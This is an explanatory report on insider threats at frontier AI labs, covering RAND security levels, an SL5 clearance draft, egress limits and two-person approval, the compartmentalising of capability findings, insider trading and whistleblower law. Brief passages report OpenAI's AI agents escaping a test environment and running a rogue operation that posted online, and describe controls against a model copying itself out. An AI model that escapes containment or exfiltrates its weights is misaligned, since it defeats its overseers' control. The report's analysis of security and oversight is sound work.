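In its 2024 report on model weights, RAND defined five security levels by the kind of attacker a lab at each level could probably stop. The table gives the definitions as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduced them in 2026. The resources listed are for a single operation.

| Level | Attackers | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | 1 | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
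| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | 1 | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | 10 | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | 100 | A year | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states, on their top priorities | 1,000 | Years | Up to $1 billion |

The level 3 figures describe the criminals. An insider, such as the senior research team member in RAND's example, usually has much less money and expertise but already has access. RAND grouped the two because defending against either takes a similar investment, although the measures only partly overlap. A lab that has spent heavily on keeping criminals out may therefore still be weak against its own staff.

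A lab at level 2 does not claim to stop insiders. A lab at level 3 should stop most insiders who act alone, but an insider working for a foreign intelligence service may be backed by the kind of resources that level 4 or 5 is meant to withstand.

RAND based the levels largely on interviews with 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, and only two were specialists in insider threats.

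In July 2025, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* stated that no company was meeting level 3. This was a brief judgement about a whole industry, and it is now well over a year old.

### What worried the experts most

To extend the levels to algorithmic insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts in 2025, half at a workshop in San Francisco and half in writing. The study lists 44 ways an attacker could obtain an insight, 38 of which come from the earlier work on weights. The six new ones include approaching former employees, drawing information out of staff in conversation and reading a screen over someone's shoulder.

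The workshop participants consistently ranked human intelligence (getting secrets from people) as the most serious kind of threat. They also worried about employees accidentally revealing information in casual conversation, at conferences or at social events, which technical controls alone can't prevent. They thought even amateurs could exploit former employees or trick current ones, because these attacks depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

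These are expert opinions about risk, not counts of leaks. The experts answered yes or no on whether each attack was feasible and whether a lab could reduce the risk. The researchers combined the answers into five-point scores and looked for gaps between what attackers could do and what the defences could stop. A high score means many experts thought an attack was feasible, but it doesn't measure how often the attack happens.

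The experts' backgrounds also affected their answers. Most of those from the intelligence world considered advanced physical protection, such as soundproofing and shielding against electronic eavesdropping, essential against foreign states. Some from traditional cybersecurity doubted that it was necessary or worth the money. The 20-person panel included three specialists in human intelligence attacks, one in AI research and one in AI safety, so a different panel might have produced a different ranking. Still, the concern about conversation fits the insider-trading cases, in which the original source often told a friend or relative.

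### What each level asks of staff

The levels are cumulative. This table shows some of the measures that each one adds for algorithmic insights.

| Level | Staff | Information and equipment |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Security training, exit procedures, protection for whistleblowers | Sensitive research goes only to teams that need it |
| 3 | Screening of new hires, spot checks, software that looks for unusual behaviour | Sensitivity labels, code names, a list of authorised people for each project, no personal devices or removable storage |
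| 4 | Reporting of relationships, strict rules on foreign travel, review of publications, compulsory holidays | Two-person access to the most sensitive insights, encryption between projects, deliberately false details that help to trace leaks |
| 5 | Government-style clearance, no remote work on insights, living quarters on site | Nobody works in more than one of the most sensitive compartments |

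The central idea is to compartmentalize information so that each person sees only what their work requires. This can help even if an insider shows no sign of trouble, but it makes collaboration harder, especially at the higher levels.

The measure that deals most directly with divided loyalties, relationship reporting, first appears at level 4, among the defences against foreign intelligence services. A lab could meet the level 3 benchmark, the first meant to stop insiders, without knowing who an evaluator's friends are. The lab would rely more on software that monitors for unusual behaviour, which a contented employee may not show.

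The false details at level 4, known as canary traps, help a lab trace a leak after it happens. If the lab gives different versions of a memo to different groups and one version turns up outside, it can start its investigation with the group that received that version. This works better for leaked documents than for conversations, because someone who summarizes a finding aloud may leave out the false detail.

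A lab can also protect different assets at different levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of weights at level 4 and insights at level 2. Such a lab would be ready for a foreign intelligence agency that wanted its weights, but its insights would be protected below the level meant to stop an insider. RAND has no separate scale for capability findings, so a lab has to decide for itself how closely to guard them.

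### A clearance system without a government

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants labs to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029, has written a more detailed plan for that level. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) set out the first draft, version 0.1, in March 2026. The task force revised it in June, so some details may have changed.

The draft sorts jobs into five sensitivity levels according to their access to the most powerful models and to critical infrastructure. An ordinary office job is at level 1, and the custodians of the weights are at level 5. (These levels rank jobs, whereas RAND's rank a lab's defences.)

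Everyone completes a disclosure form modelled on the SF-86, the questionnaire the US government uses for security clearances. For jobs at levels 4 and 5, the lab also interviews employees and their references. It repeats the screening every 18 months at level 1 and every 13 months at level 5, and sooner if monitoring raises a concern.

The obligations grow with the job:

- At levels 1 and 2, staff sign a confidentiality agreement and acknowledge that the lab monitors them.
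- At level 3, they must also report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs.
- At level 4, they must give notice of travel and accept that some actions need a second person's approval.
- At level 5, they follow special rules for custodians and accept restrictions after they leave.

Only level 5 staff may enter the most secure areas without an escort, and at least two authorised people must be there at all times. At least one custodian must take part in approving any operation on the weights.

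Thiergart and colleagues call this the strongest feasible private version of a government clearance, but they doubt it's strong enough. A company can use only information it can lawfully obtain, while the attackers their draft considers include the world's most capable intelligence services. The draft lists whether government help is needed as an open question. *AI Security Priorities* also calls for vetting suited to AI work and for governments to share classified warnings with labs, but its experts did not include vetting among the ten most important priorities.

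The system also covers some loyalties better than others. It would require an engineer in a level 3 job to report a foreign contact, but the draft's obligations do not mention a flatmate with a start-up or a former teammate at a rival lab. Another weakness is that the system ranks jobs by access to models and infrastructure, so an employee who has read an alarming test result but can't access the weights could have a low-ranking job and few obligations.

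OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer both contributed to the draft. According to the acknowledgements, contributors do not necessarily endorse it. Their involvement is also not evidence that either company follows the rules.

### Why weights are easier to hold than findings

Labs can protect weights well because the file is large and few people need to read it. RAND notes that most uses of a model do not require flexible access to the full weights. Staff can query the model while the file stays on a guarded server. Central storage also means fewer copies and fewer places for a security team to watch. In RAND's scheme, weights stay off laptops from level 2 upwards.

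Approval by two people means that a single insider can't act alone. How much this helps depends on who the second person is. Take the earlier lab of 5,000 staff and suppose that five of them would be willing to take the weights. If one of the five makes a request and the lab picks the approver at random, the chance that the approver is also willing is:

4 ÷ 4,999 ≈ 0.08%

Now suppose that all five believe in the same cause and work in a team of 50 that approves its own requests:

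4 ÷ 49 ≈ 8%

The second chance is about 100 times higher. Loyalty to a cause can bring willing people together, which debt or a private grudge usually doesn't. The US government standard that the SL5 draft builds on suggests rotating approvers to make collusion harder. Choosing them from other teams would also help.

Limits on outgoing data make use of the file's size. Suppose that a lab restricts all traffic leaving its weight servers to one megabit per second. A one-terabyte file contains eight trillion bits:

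8,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 1,000,000 bits per second = 8,000,000 seconds ≈ 93 days

A security team would have three months to notice the transfer. The SL5 draft puts this kind of physical limit around the computers that hold the weights, so that it would still work if other defences failed. Staff would have to carry larger amounts of data between sites on encrypted storage devices.

Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had introduced early limits on outgoing data and required two people to authorise access to model weights. It said that slowing outgoing data would give it time to detect and stop a theft.

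None of the three controls stops an insider from leaking a capability finding. The 70-byte result about novices and biology would pass through the same connection in less than a thousandth of a second, and an evaluator who remembers it could tell a friend without using the connection or getting a colleague's approval.

A lab could require two people to approve access to a detailed report. This would at least create a record of who had read it, but the readers could still repeat what they learned.

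### What the labs promise

Anthropic has been unusually explicit about which insiders its ASL-3 security standard did not cover. ASL-3, short for AI Safety Level 3, is part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which matches safeguards to the dangers of its models, and is separate from RAND's level 3. Until May 2025, the standard explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". On 14 May, Anthropic widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders, and called the revision minor.

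The change was larger than it sounds because Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) defined a sophisticated insider by access to the systems that process weights, including the ability to request more access, rather than by skill. The definition could therefore cover the engineers best placed to take the weights. Anthropic still promised controls against "basic insider risk", which it defined as risk from insiders with no persistent or time-limited access to those systems. Eight days after the change, it applied ASL-3 to a model for the first time when it released Claude Opus 4.

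Anthropic has since replaced that policy several times. On 2 December 2026 it listed version 3.4, in force since July, as current. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is organised around a safety roadmap and regular risk reports, and moves its notes on the ASL system to an appendix. The 2025 footnote is therefore good evidence of what Anthropic was willing to promise then, but it does not settle which insiders the company promises to stop today.

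Anthropic now also counts weight security among its safeguards against misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend (*Risk Report*, August 2026). A limit on outgoing data works the same way whether an employee or an AI system is trying to copy the weights.

Google DeepMind has used RAND's scale directly in its Frontier Safety Framework. The February 2025 version recommended security in line with level 2 for models that could give significant help with biological or chemical weapons, level 3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and level 4 for models that could fully automate it. Of these levels, only 3 and 4 are meant to stop insiders under RAND's definitions, so the security recommended for models that could help with weapons did not have to protect against Google's own staff.

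OpenAI says its security program covers insiders as well as criminals and states. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that researchers from the security firm Cathedral would use its AI models to look for weaknesses in its defences. Such a test can find a badly protected server, but is less likely to show whether an employee would tell a former colleague about a research result.

All three companies have also signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Companies can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, they should state which attackers their defences are meant to stop, and these must include insiders.

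The code's insider measures include background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, access to unreleased weights. Companies should also train staff to recognise and report insider threats. The code counts a model that copies itself out of the company as an insider threat, and its measures include barriers around models to prevent this. Companies may use other measures that achieve the same aims. The background checks, like most of the labs' own commitments, concern weights, so they need not cover someone who knows only test results.

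### Warnings inside OpenAI

The most detailed public account of security practice at a frontier lab is critical of OpenAI and relies mainly on unnamed sources. *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne, draws on five people familiar with the company's practices. They said employees had been warning senior leaders and the board about weak security since before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Some of those employees came to believe that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security.

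Their main complaint was that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access could see technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The company also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub, a code-sharing platform, and Slack, a messaging service. The repository's size and complexity may once have offered some protection, but AI agents can now search it quickly.

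OpenAI disputes part of this account, saying that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls and that the shared repository does not contain model weights. One of the five people agreed that the company had restricted access to sensitive work. Both accounts could be true, because a lab can guard its weights closely while leaving many of its techniques open to most of its engineers. That would match RAND's example of a lab that protects the two at different levels.

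Thibault Sottiaux, a senior product executive at OpenAI, reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure in August 2026, according to one person familiar with the matter. The reported reassignment came before OpenAI dismissed the three safety researchers or found the recording device, but after its AI agents had escaped from a test environment, so worry about insiders may not have been the main reason.

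Employees had warned about that danger too. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reported that two of them had emailed top executives months before the escape. Executives told them that testing had to move quickly for OpenAI to release its models on time. This dispute was about testing AI models, but it supports the claim that commercial pressure affected security decisions. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, made the same argument about the whole industry, writing that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

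The recording device case shows why broad access matters even when nobody takes weights. AsiaOne reported that, according to a court filing, Abdulrahman Alfozan used an AI tool for OpenAI employees to find internal documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. He also allegedly looked for which officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers. The Saudi royal he was in contact with had tried to recruit him for a new AI venture, so a job may have been part of the attraction. His lawyers did not respond to Reuters' request for comment, and the allegations have not been tested in court.

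Brass-Gershovich and colleagues had warned about such tools a few months earlier. An internal assistant with broad access can reveal restricted information to an employee who isn't allowed to see it. No public evidence shows that this happened in Alfozan's case, and he may have been allowed to read every document he found. But if a lab restricts a test report to 60 people and lets its assistant read the report and answer anyone's questions about it, many more people can learn the result.

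## How much of the bank model would work in an AI lab?

An AI lab could copy most of a bank's record-keeping. It could list the people who know a secret, approve each addition to the list, and set a date for deciding whether the secret still needs keeping. It could not copy the check on trades, because someone who learns what a model can do rarely has to buy or sell anything to use the knowledge. Losing that check is serious because dealers in the shekel market seem to have respected their barrier only once a regulator enforced it, and trades are what a financial regulator can see.

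### Six things a barrier needs

A bank's barrier depends on six conditions. Model weights meet most of them, while a capability finding meets few.

| Condition | Secret merger | Model weights | Capability finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| A defined secret | Yes, the offer and its terms | Yes, a particular file | Partly; someone must decide which results count |
| A known list of holders | Yes, with gaps in practice | Yes, if the file stays on a few servers | Only for the written report |
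| A date when secrecy ends | The announcement, or the end of talks | None, unless the lab publishes the file or it becomes obsolete | Often the model's release, though some details stay dangerous |
| A trace when someone uses the secret | Trades | Copying leaves one; running a stolen copy elsewhere may not | Usually none |
| An outside supervisor | Financial regulators | Partly, through European rules | Little, except where securities law applies |
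| A personal penalty | Fines, bans and prison | Dismissal, lawsuits and prison | Dismissal, perhaps a lawsuit |

The secrecy of model weights has no end date, but this matters less than it would for a merger because few people need to open the file and nobody could repeat its contents. The trace left by a transfer is less useful for detecting theft than it looks, because a lab that misses the transfer may never learn that someone is running a copy.

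It is harder to say when a finding begins than when a deal does. An evaluator may notice on Monday that a model's answers are surprisingly good, have a score by Wednesday and confirm it two weeks later, and she could tell a friend at any point. Banks have the same problem with deals that are still only ideas, which is why bankers should notify the control room early. A lab's evaluators could also give early notice if the lab decided before testing which scores would require it.

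Evaluation findings are also harder to keep secret than merger plans. A trader can't discover a planned merger by himself, but any employee with access to an unreleased model can reproduce the evaluators' findings by asking it the same questions. A list of people who have read the report would miss that employee. To keep a complete list, the lab would also have to record or limit who uses the model before its safeguards are ready.

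The last two conditions are also weak for findings. The European code of practice directs its background checks at people with access to weights. Penalties depend on proof, and Linwei Ding's conviction rested on files he had copied from Google. A test result may also qualify as a trade secret, but if an employee told a friend about it in conversation, a prosecutor would need evidence of what was said.

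### One dangerous finding, from test to release

Suppose evaluators find that an unreleased model gives real help with a dangerous biological task. The procedure below is invented, but most of its steps come from banking.

The evaluators tell the lab's control room the same day, before they have confirmed the result. The control room is a small unit that reports to neither the research nor the product teams. It gives the finding a code name that reveals nothing about the subject, and it opens a list.

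| Who is on the list | People | What they receive |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators who ran the test | 6 | The full results |
| Engineers building safeguards | 5 | The kinds of request to block |
| Executives who decide on release | 4 | The conclusion, and how sure the evaluators are |
| Lawyers, security staff and the control room | 3 | The conclusion and the list itself |
| Government biosecurity specialists | 2 | The conclusion, and any details they need |
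| Total | 20 | |

Other employees receive instructions without the reason. Product managers, for example, need to know that a launch will be delayed, but not why. But an instruction can reveal a secret, as a lowered risk limit may have done in German banks. If the lab delays a launch only when it finds something alarming, everyone will guess the reason. It could instead hold every model for a review of the same minimum length, though this would also delay harmless models.

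Now the engineers want advice from a virologist at a university. One of them asks the control room, which records why the engineers need her and what they propose to tell her. Someone from the control room then calls her, even if the engineer is an old friend of hers, and asks whether she would accept confidential information that she can't share with colleagues before a stated date. She can refuse without having learned any of it. If she agrees, she signs an acknowledgement, receives a summary and becomes the 21st person on the list.

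This record would protect the employee as well as the lab. OpenAI and the researchers it dismissed disagree about what the researchers were free to discuss with outside safety organisations. A signed record of what they could share, and with whom, might have prevented that dispute or settled part of it.

The four executives sit above the barrier, along with the lawyers and the control room. The lab should name each of them on the list and give a reason, so that the group doesn't grow to hundreds of people, as it did on one bank deal.

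Someone also has to check the control room, preferably a person who gains nothing from an early launch. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to sell shares to the public, describes one possible model, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic intends the trust to be an independent body of "financially disinterested trustees" with expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security. The trust can generally choose a majority of the board. Trustees like these could inspect the list and question long delays, although they would still belong to the company's own structure and lack a regulator's powers.

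The control room reviews the finding's status every 30 days, and also when the safeguards pass their tests, when another lab publishes a similar result, or when the lab releases or abandons the model. On release, the lab publishes the conclusion, perhaps in a public risk report like the one Anthropic issued in February 2026, and the virologist may then discuss it. The test questions and the model's answers stay restricted because they could help an attacker with other models. If the lab abandons the model, no release will end the secrecy, so the control room has to decide whether 21 people must keep quiet indefinitely.

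### Why 200 people are so much riskier than 20

The original list had 20 names. It could easily have had 200 if the lab had added all the product managers, directors and remaining safety staff. Assume that each person independently has a 1% chance of disclosing the finding in a year. The 1% is only for illustration.

The chance that everyone stays silent is 0.99 multiplied by itself once for each person, and the chance of at least one disclosure is whatever remains:

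20 people: 1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

200 people: 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

With 200 people, the lab should expect about two disclosures a year even though 99% of the list can be trusted.

Publishing sooner also lowers the chance of a leak. If the lab publishes after three months, and people are equally likely to talk at any time, the chance that at least one of 200 people talks falls to about 39%. For 20 people, it falls to about 5%. The benefit is probably smaller in practice, because people may talk while the news is fresh, as the original sources in Ahern's insider-trading cases tended to do.

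Shared loyalties undermine the assumption that people decide independently. Those on the list may have trained in the same laboratory or agree that hospitals deserve a warning. Imagine that in nine years out of ten nobody talks. In the tenth, a dispute over whether to publish gives every person on the list a 10% chance of disclosing the finding. Each person's average is still 1% a year, but the results look very different:

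20 people: 0.1 × (1 − 0.9²⁰) ≈ 9%

200 people: 0.1 × (1 − 0.9²⁰⁰) ≈ 10%

When people share a loyalty, their disclosures all fall in the same year, so the chance of at least one disclosure is lower than before. In that year, though, a list of 200 people produces about 20 disclosures. Cutting the list to 20 people reduces that to about two but hardly changes the chance that the secret gets out. The lab would gain more by resolving the dispute or by choosing people with different outside ties.

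People can also influence each other directly. If one evaluator tells a friend and nothing bad happens, a colleague may decide that doing so is acceptable. This makes a second disclosure more likely, though it doesn't affect the chance of a first, and a rival or journalist may believe a rumour once it has a second source.

### What separation costs researchers

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate a drawback of short lists by showing how one question would be handled at different RAND security levels. In their example, a fictional researcher, Dr. Chen, needs to know how the efficiency of a secret training recipe depends on the data so that she can decide which training data her lab should prioritise.

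With no separation between teams, she messages a colleague, and he pastes the entire recipe into a channel that dozens of employees can read. At level 2, her manager asks the head of the recipe team, who sends a summary. At level 3, a researcher cleared to see the recipe writes a version that omits the techniques, and monitoring software flags the transfer because the two teams have never exchanged anything. At level 4, two people must approve her request, and her copy contains a unique marker.

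By level 5, Dr. Chen doesn't know who works on the recipe. Her request goes through administrators, two researchers write the answer, a security officer reviews it, and staff hand it over on a storage device at a designated place. A question that once took two people and a message now takes at least five people. The answer may also be less useful, because the researchers can't easily ask what she plans to do with it, and she can't tell what they left out.

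The scenario explains the levels but doesn't measure how much research a lab would lose. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the constraints to become noticeable at level 3 and to change how the whole organisation works at levels 4 and 5. The level 5 rule confining people to a single top-level compartment is especially awkward in AI research because researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. The experts they consulted mostly agreed that strong security was necessary and expensive, but disagreed about whether the protection was worth the disruption.

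Separation can also make a capability finding less reliable. The six evaluators in the biological example might have made a mistake that a colleague outside the barrier would spot at once. A false alarm would hold up a harmless model, and a missed danger could be much worse. Adding one independent reviewer to the list of 20 seems worthwhile, since it raises the chance of a disclosure only from 18% to 19% under the independence assumption, but adding everyone who might have a useful opinion does not seem worth the extra risk.

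Security staff increasingly worry that internal AI assistants will reveal restricted material, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. An assistant that does so can undo the separation without anyone noticing. Anthropic had roughly 5,300 employees when its shares began trading, according to *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026). If 1% of a workforce that size learned the biological finding from an assistant, the number of people who know it would grow from 20 to 73, and the yearly chance of a disclosure would rise from 18% to 52%.

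The control room would not know about the extra 53. The lab can prevent much of this by letting the assistant search only the files that the person asking may open. That check fails if someone has pasted the result into an unrestricted document. It also fails if the lab has trained the assistant on the report, because the model then contains the information and can reveal it without opening a file. From level 2, RAND's framework controls the use of sensitive insights as training data. At level 4, software marks any file derived from a restricted one, so that the same restrictions apply to it.

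### Would declaring a friendship help?

Banks ask staff to declare outside interests, and a lab could ask its evaluators to do the same. Psychologists have tested a related practice, in which advisers tell clients about a conflict of interest. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that this can backfire. Clients didn't discount the advice enough, and some advisers exaggerated more, partly because they felt that having warned clients entitled them to. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) explored these mechanisms further. Not every later experiment has found the effect.

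Whether the adviser can avoid the conflict seems to make a large difference. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) showed advisers a grid of 900 dots and told them that 409 were filled in. Their clients saw only nine of the dots and earned $5 for a nearly correct estimate of the total. The advisers earned up to $10 if the client guessed too high. Their advice was too high by an average of 29 dots when they did not have to disclose this incentive, and by 92 when they did.

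In a second experiment, advisers could choose to be paid for accuracy instead. Without disclosure, 63% kept the payment that rewarded misleading the client, but only 33% did so when they would have to reveal it. With disclosure, 35% of clients gave a nearly correct answer, compared with 14% without it. Most of the advisers who turned down the conflict of interest gave an ethical reason.

A third experiment, with 248 university alumni as advisers, added voluntary disclosure. The share of advisers who accepted the conflict of interest was 39% with no disclosure, 16% when disclosure was compulsory and 23% when it was voluntary. Clients in the voluntary group learned when an adviser had chosen not to disclose, so silence looked suspicious. A lab could get a similar effect by asking everyone to sign a form each year, including those with nothing to declare.

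These experiments are only a rough guide to an AI lab. The advisers disclosed a financial conflict to the person they might mislead, and the harm was bad advice. An evaluator at a lab would declare a friendship to her employer, and the harm would be a leak, which the experiments didn't test because nobody in them had to keep a secret.

The difference between avoidable and unavoidable conflicts is still useful. An evaluator can sell her shares in a biotech start-up or turn down a paid advisory role, and having to declare these interests gives her a reason to do so. She can't stop being someone's sister, and a lab shouldn't ask her to drop her friends. Declaring those ties does little unless the lab acts on the information. *The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023) argues more generally for policies that resolve conflicts of interest instead of only revealing them.

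A bank can resolve a conflict of interest by moving the employee to another deal, because other bankers can do his job. A lab may have only three people who can judge a virology test, and all of them know other virologists. Their professional ties come with the expertise they were hired for, so the lab can't exclude everyone who has such ties.

The lab could instead use the declaration to plan ahead. An evaluator might name two university colleagues who would have good reason to learn of a dangerous result, and the control room could decide in advance when it would tell them. If a result worried her, she could then rely on that plan instead of calling them herself. No experiment has tested whether this would make her less likely to talk, but it addresses her motive for talking, which a form alone does not.

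### When a test result becomes market news

Securities law already supplies some of the missing supervision. Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq in November 2026. OpenAI had filed confidentially for a listing in June, according to PitchBook (2026), and Google's parent company has been public for many years. An undisclosed finding at a listed lab can therefore be material non-public information about the lab itself.

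The biological result would probably qualify if it delayed an important model by several months, because investors would expect lower sales. An evaluator who knew about the delay could not lawfully sell her shares before it became public. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Salman*, she also could not give the information to a friend so that he could trade on it.

The money at stake is considerable. Compton reports that Anthropic's employees held shares worth a combined $232 billion after the listing:

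$232,000,000,000 ÷ 5,300 ≈ $44 million each

This is an average, and the shares are surely not spread evenly. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that insiders still had billions of shares they could not yet sell. An employee under such a lock-up can't sell her own shares, but she can still tip a friend. The share price fell from $111.50 at the opening to $88.30 at Friday's close in its first three days of trading, so a well-timed trade could be very profitable.

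The legal test measures importance to investors, which is a poor guide to danger. News that a model beats its rivals at office work could move the share price without helping anyone do harm. A result that would help an attacker might barely affect sales, especially if the lab can fix the problem before launch. A lab that relied on its securities lawyers to decide what to restrict would guard the office result more carefully. Securities law also stops restricting the use of a secret once it becomes public, but the details of a dangerous test can remain harmful for years.

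A company can prevent insider trading either by restricting information or by restricting trades. In July 2026, Anthropic was considering requiring all employees to sell shares through preset plans, which fix the timing, amount and price in advance. Mehraj, relaying a report by The Information for Reuters, wrote that it was unclear whether the company had decided. Such a rule would be unusual for ordinary staff. *Anthropic考虑IPO后要求所有员工按固定计划卖股，打破行业惯例*, 董's account of the same report, cites a law firm's finding that only 13% of the companies in the S&P 100 share index required or encouraged even directors and executives to trade exclusively through such plans.

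According to 董, Anthropic wanted information to keep flowing freely among its staff after the listing. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, speaks to employees at length twice a month and often writes frankly on Slack. In a 2023 podcast, he said the company strictly limits access to information that truly needs protection and tries to be open about the rest.

Preset plans suit that culture because they let an employee learn a secret without being able to time a sale around it. They would spare researchers some of Dr. Chen's difficulties. But they protect the stock market from insider trading without protecting the secret itself, and a lab that solved its insider-trading problem with them would have one less reason to keep its lists short.

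### Bets on what a lab will do

Prediction markets let people bet on events, such as whether a company will replace its chief executive by a certain date. An insider can use them to profit from a secret even if the employer has no listed shares. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, which quotes Wired, reports that OpenAI dismissed an employee for using confidential company information on markets such as Polymarket. OpenAI has not named the employee or described the bets, so it is not publicly known whether any of them concerned a capability finding.

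A spokesperson said that OpenAI's policies bar employees from using confidential information "for personal gain, including in prediction markets". Other companies have begun to write similar rules. Intelligize's *Easy Prediction for 2026* reports that the web-hosting company GoDaddy extended its insider-trading policy to these markets. One law firm recommends banning all bets on the employer and requiring staff in sensitive jobs to disclose their accounts.

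Bets can leave a record that a conversation does not. The prediction market Kalshi noticed that one user had traded about $4,000 with near-perfect success on markets about the YouTube star MrBeast, and identified him as a video editor at MrBeast's company. Fortune (2026) reports that Kalshi suspended him for two years, fined him $20,000 and alerted federal regulators, and that his employer then fired him.

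American regulators have used a rule against trading on confidential government information in certain markets for the first time, according to Intelligize. The rule might apply to the two government specialists on the biological list if they bet on a delayed launch.

All of these rules depend on somebody trying to profit, so they would miss an evaluator who tells a friend at a hospital about the biological result to protect his patients.

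## What do loyalty controls cost in warnings, fairness and trust?

An evaluator at a lab who tells a friend at a hospital about a dangerous test result may be right that somebody outside the lab needs to know. A rule that keeps her quiet protects the secret from attackers and rivals, but it can also hide the danger from people who could act on it. Californian and European law now protects some AI employees who report dangers to their employers or to governments. Neither generally protects someone who goes to an outside safety evaluator, and neither would a federal bill now before Congress.

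Loyalty controls can also make staff trust a lab less. An American campaign against Chinese espionage frightened many scientists who had not been accused of anything. In one experiment, people cheated more when they thought someone was monitoring them.

### How secrecy can hide a danger

The more alarming a finding is, the fewer people a lab is likely to tell, and outsiders can't ask about a result they have never heard of. The list of 20 people in the biological example included two government specialists. Without them, everyone who knew would have worked for the company, including four executives who might have had the most to gain from a launch.

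US Senator Richard Blumenthal raised this problem in a September 2026 letter to OpenAI, citing a report that the company had given METR and Redwood data on only one week of its agents' rogue operation (Blumenthal 2026). Other researchers then found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Blumenthal also repeated a remark that Time attributed to an OpenAI staff member, that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company. The letter is not a finding, and OpenAI may have had good reasons to limit what the investigators saw. But if the staff member was right, employees knew of a pattern that the investigators would have struggled to discover on their own.

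Many warnings reveal no secrets. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could become too powerful for people to control. The speaker of the New York City Council asked him to testify at a hearing in October, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). He could defend his view in public without disclosing a test result. A warning is harder to handle when nobody will act on it without confidential evidence.

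Some agreements block warnings but do little for security, because they forbid criticism of the company whether or not it contains a secret. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

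### What California protects

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It bars developers of the most powerful models from retaliating against certain employees who report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, and from forbidding such reports by contract. According to the text on FindLaw, the protection applies to reports made to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or fix the problem.

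SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic risks only if they are responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that this could mean much of a lab's staff or only part of its safety team, and that a court may have to decide. Other employees can still report breaches of the law, including SB 53 itself. Contractors generally have no protection, although labs often use them to test models. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed who qualifies.

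According to Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*, a catastrophic risk must also threaten death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must contribute in one of a few ways, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. The evaluator in the biological example would probably qualify if she reported her result to the attorney general. If she thought an attack could hurt 40 people at most, she would need a breach of the law to report instead.

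SB 53 does not protect an employee who reports a danger to an outside evaluator such as METR. She may still talk to METR when the lab has asked her to, but her protection then depends on the lab's permission, and the October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI showed that a lab and its employees can disagree about what that permission covered. LawAI points out that SB 53 also does not protect evaluation companies if a lab retaliates against them for reporting a danger.

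SB 53 is more generous to employees who reach court. An employee must show that her report probably contributed to the punishment. The lab must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished her anyway. This matters because employers usually give another reason. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues observe that almost nobody can prove retaliation in such a case.

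The state's own penalty is small, at up to $10,000 per violation. Under SB 53 a "large" developer has revenue of more than $500 million a year:

$500,000,000 ÷ 525,600 minutes in a year ≈ $951 a minute

$10,000 ÷ $951 ≈ 10.5 minutes

Even the smallest company in that group earns the amount of the fine in under 11 minutes. LawAI thinks a lawsuit by the employee is more likely to deter companies, since a court can award damages and order the company to stop.

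### Europe and the federal bill

The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of many EU laws, and since 2 August 2026 these have included the AI Act, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The directive covers contractors and suppliers as well as employees, though artificialintelligenceact.eu warns that some member states may be slow to apply it. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, adds that the protection is for people whose contracts fall under EU law. A researcher with a Californian contract may therefore be able to report a breach to the European Commission but have no EU protection if her employer finds out.

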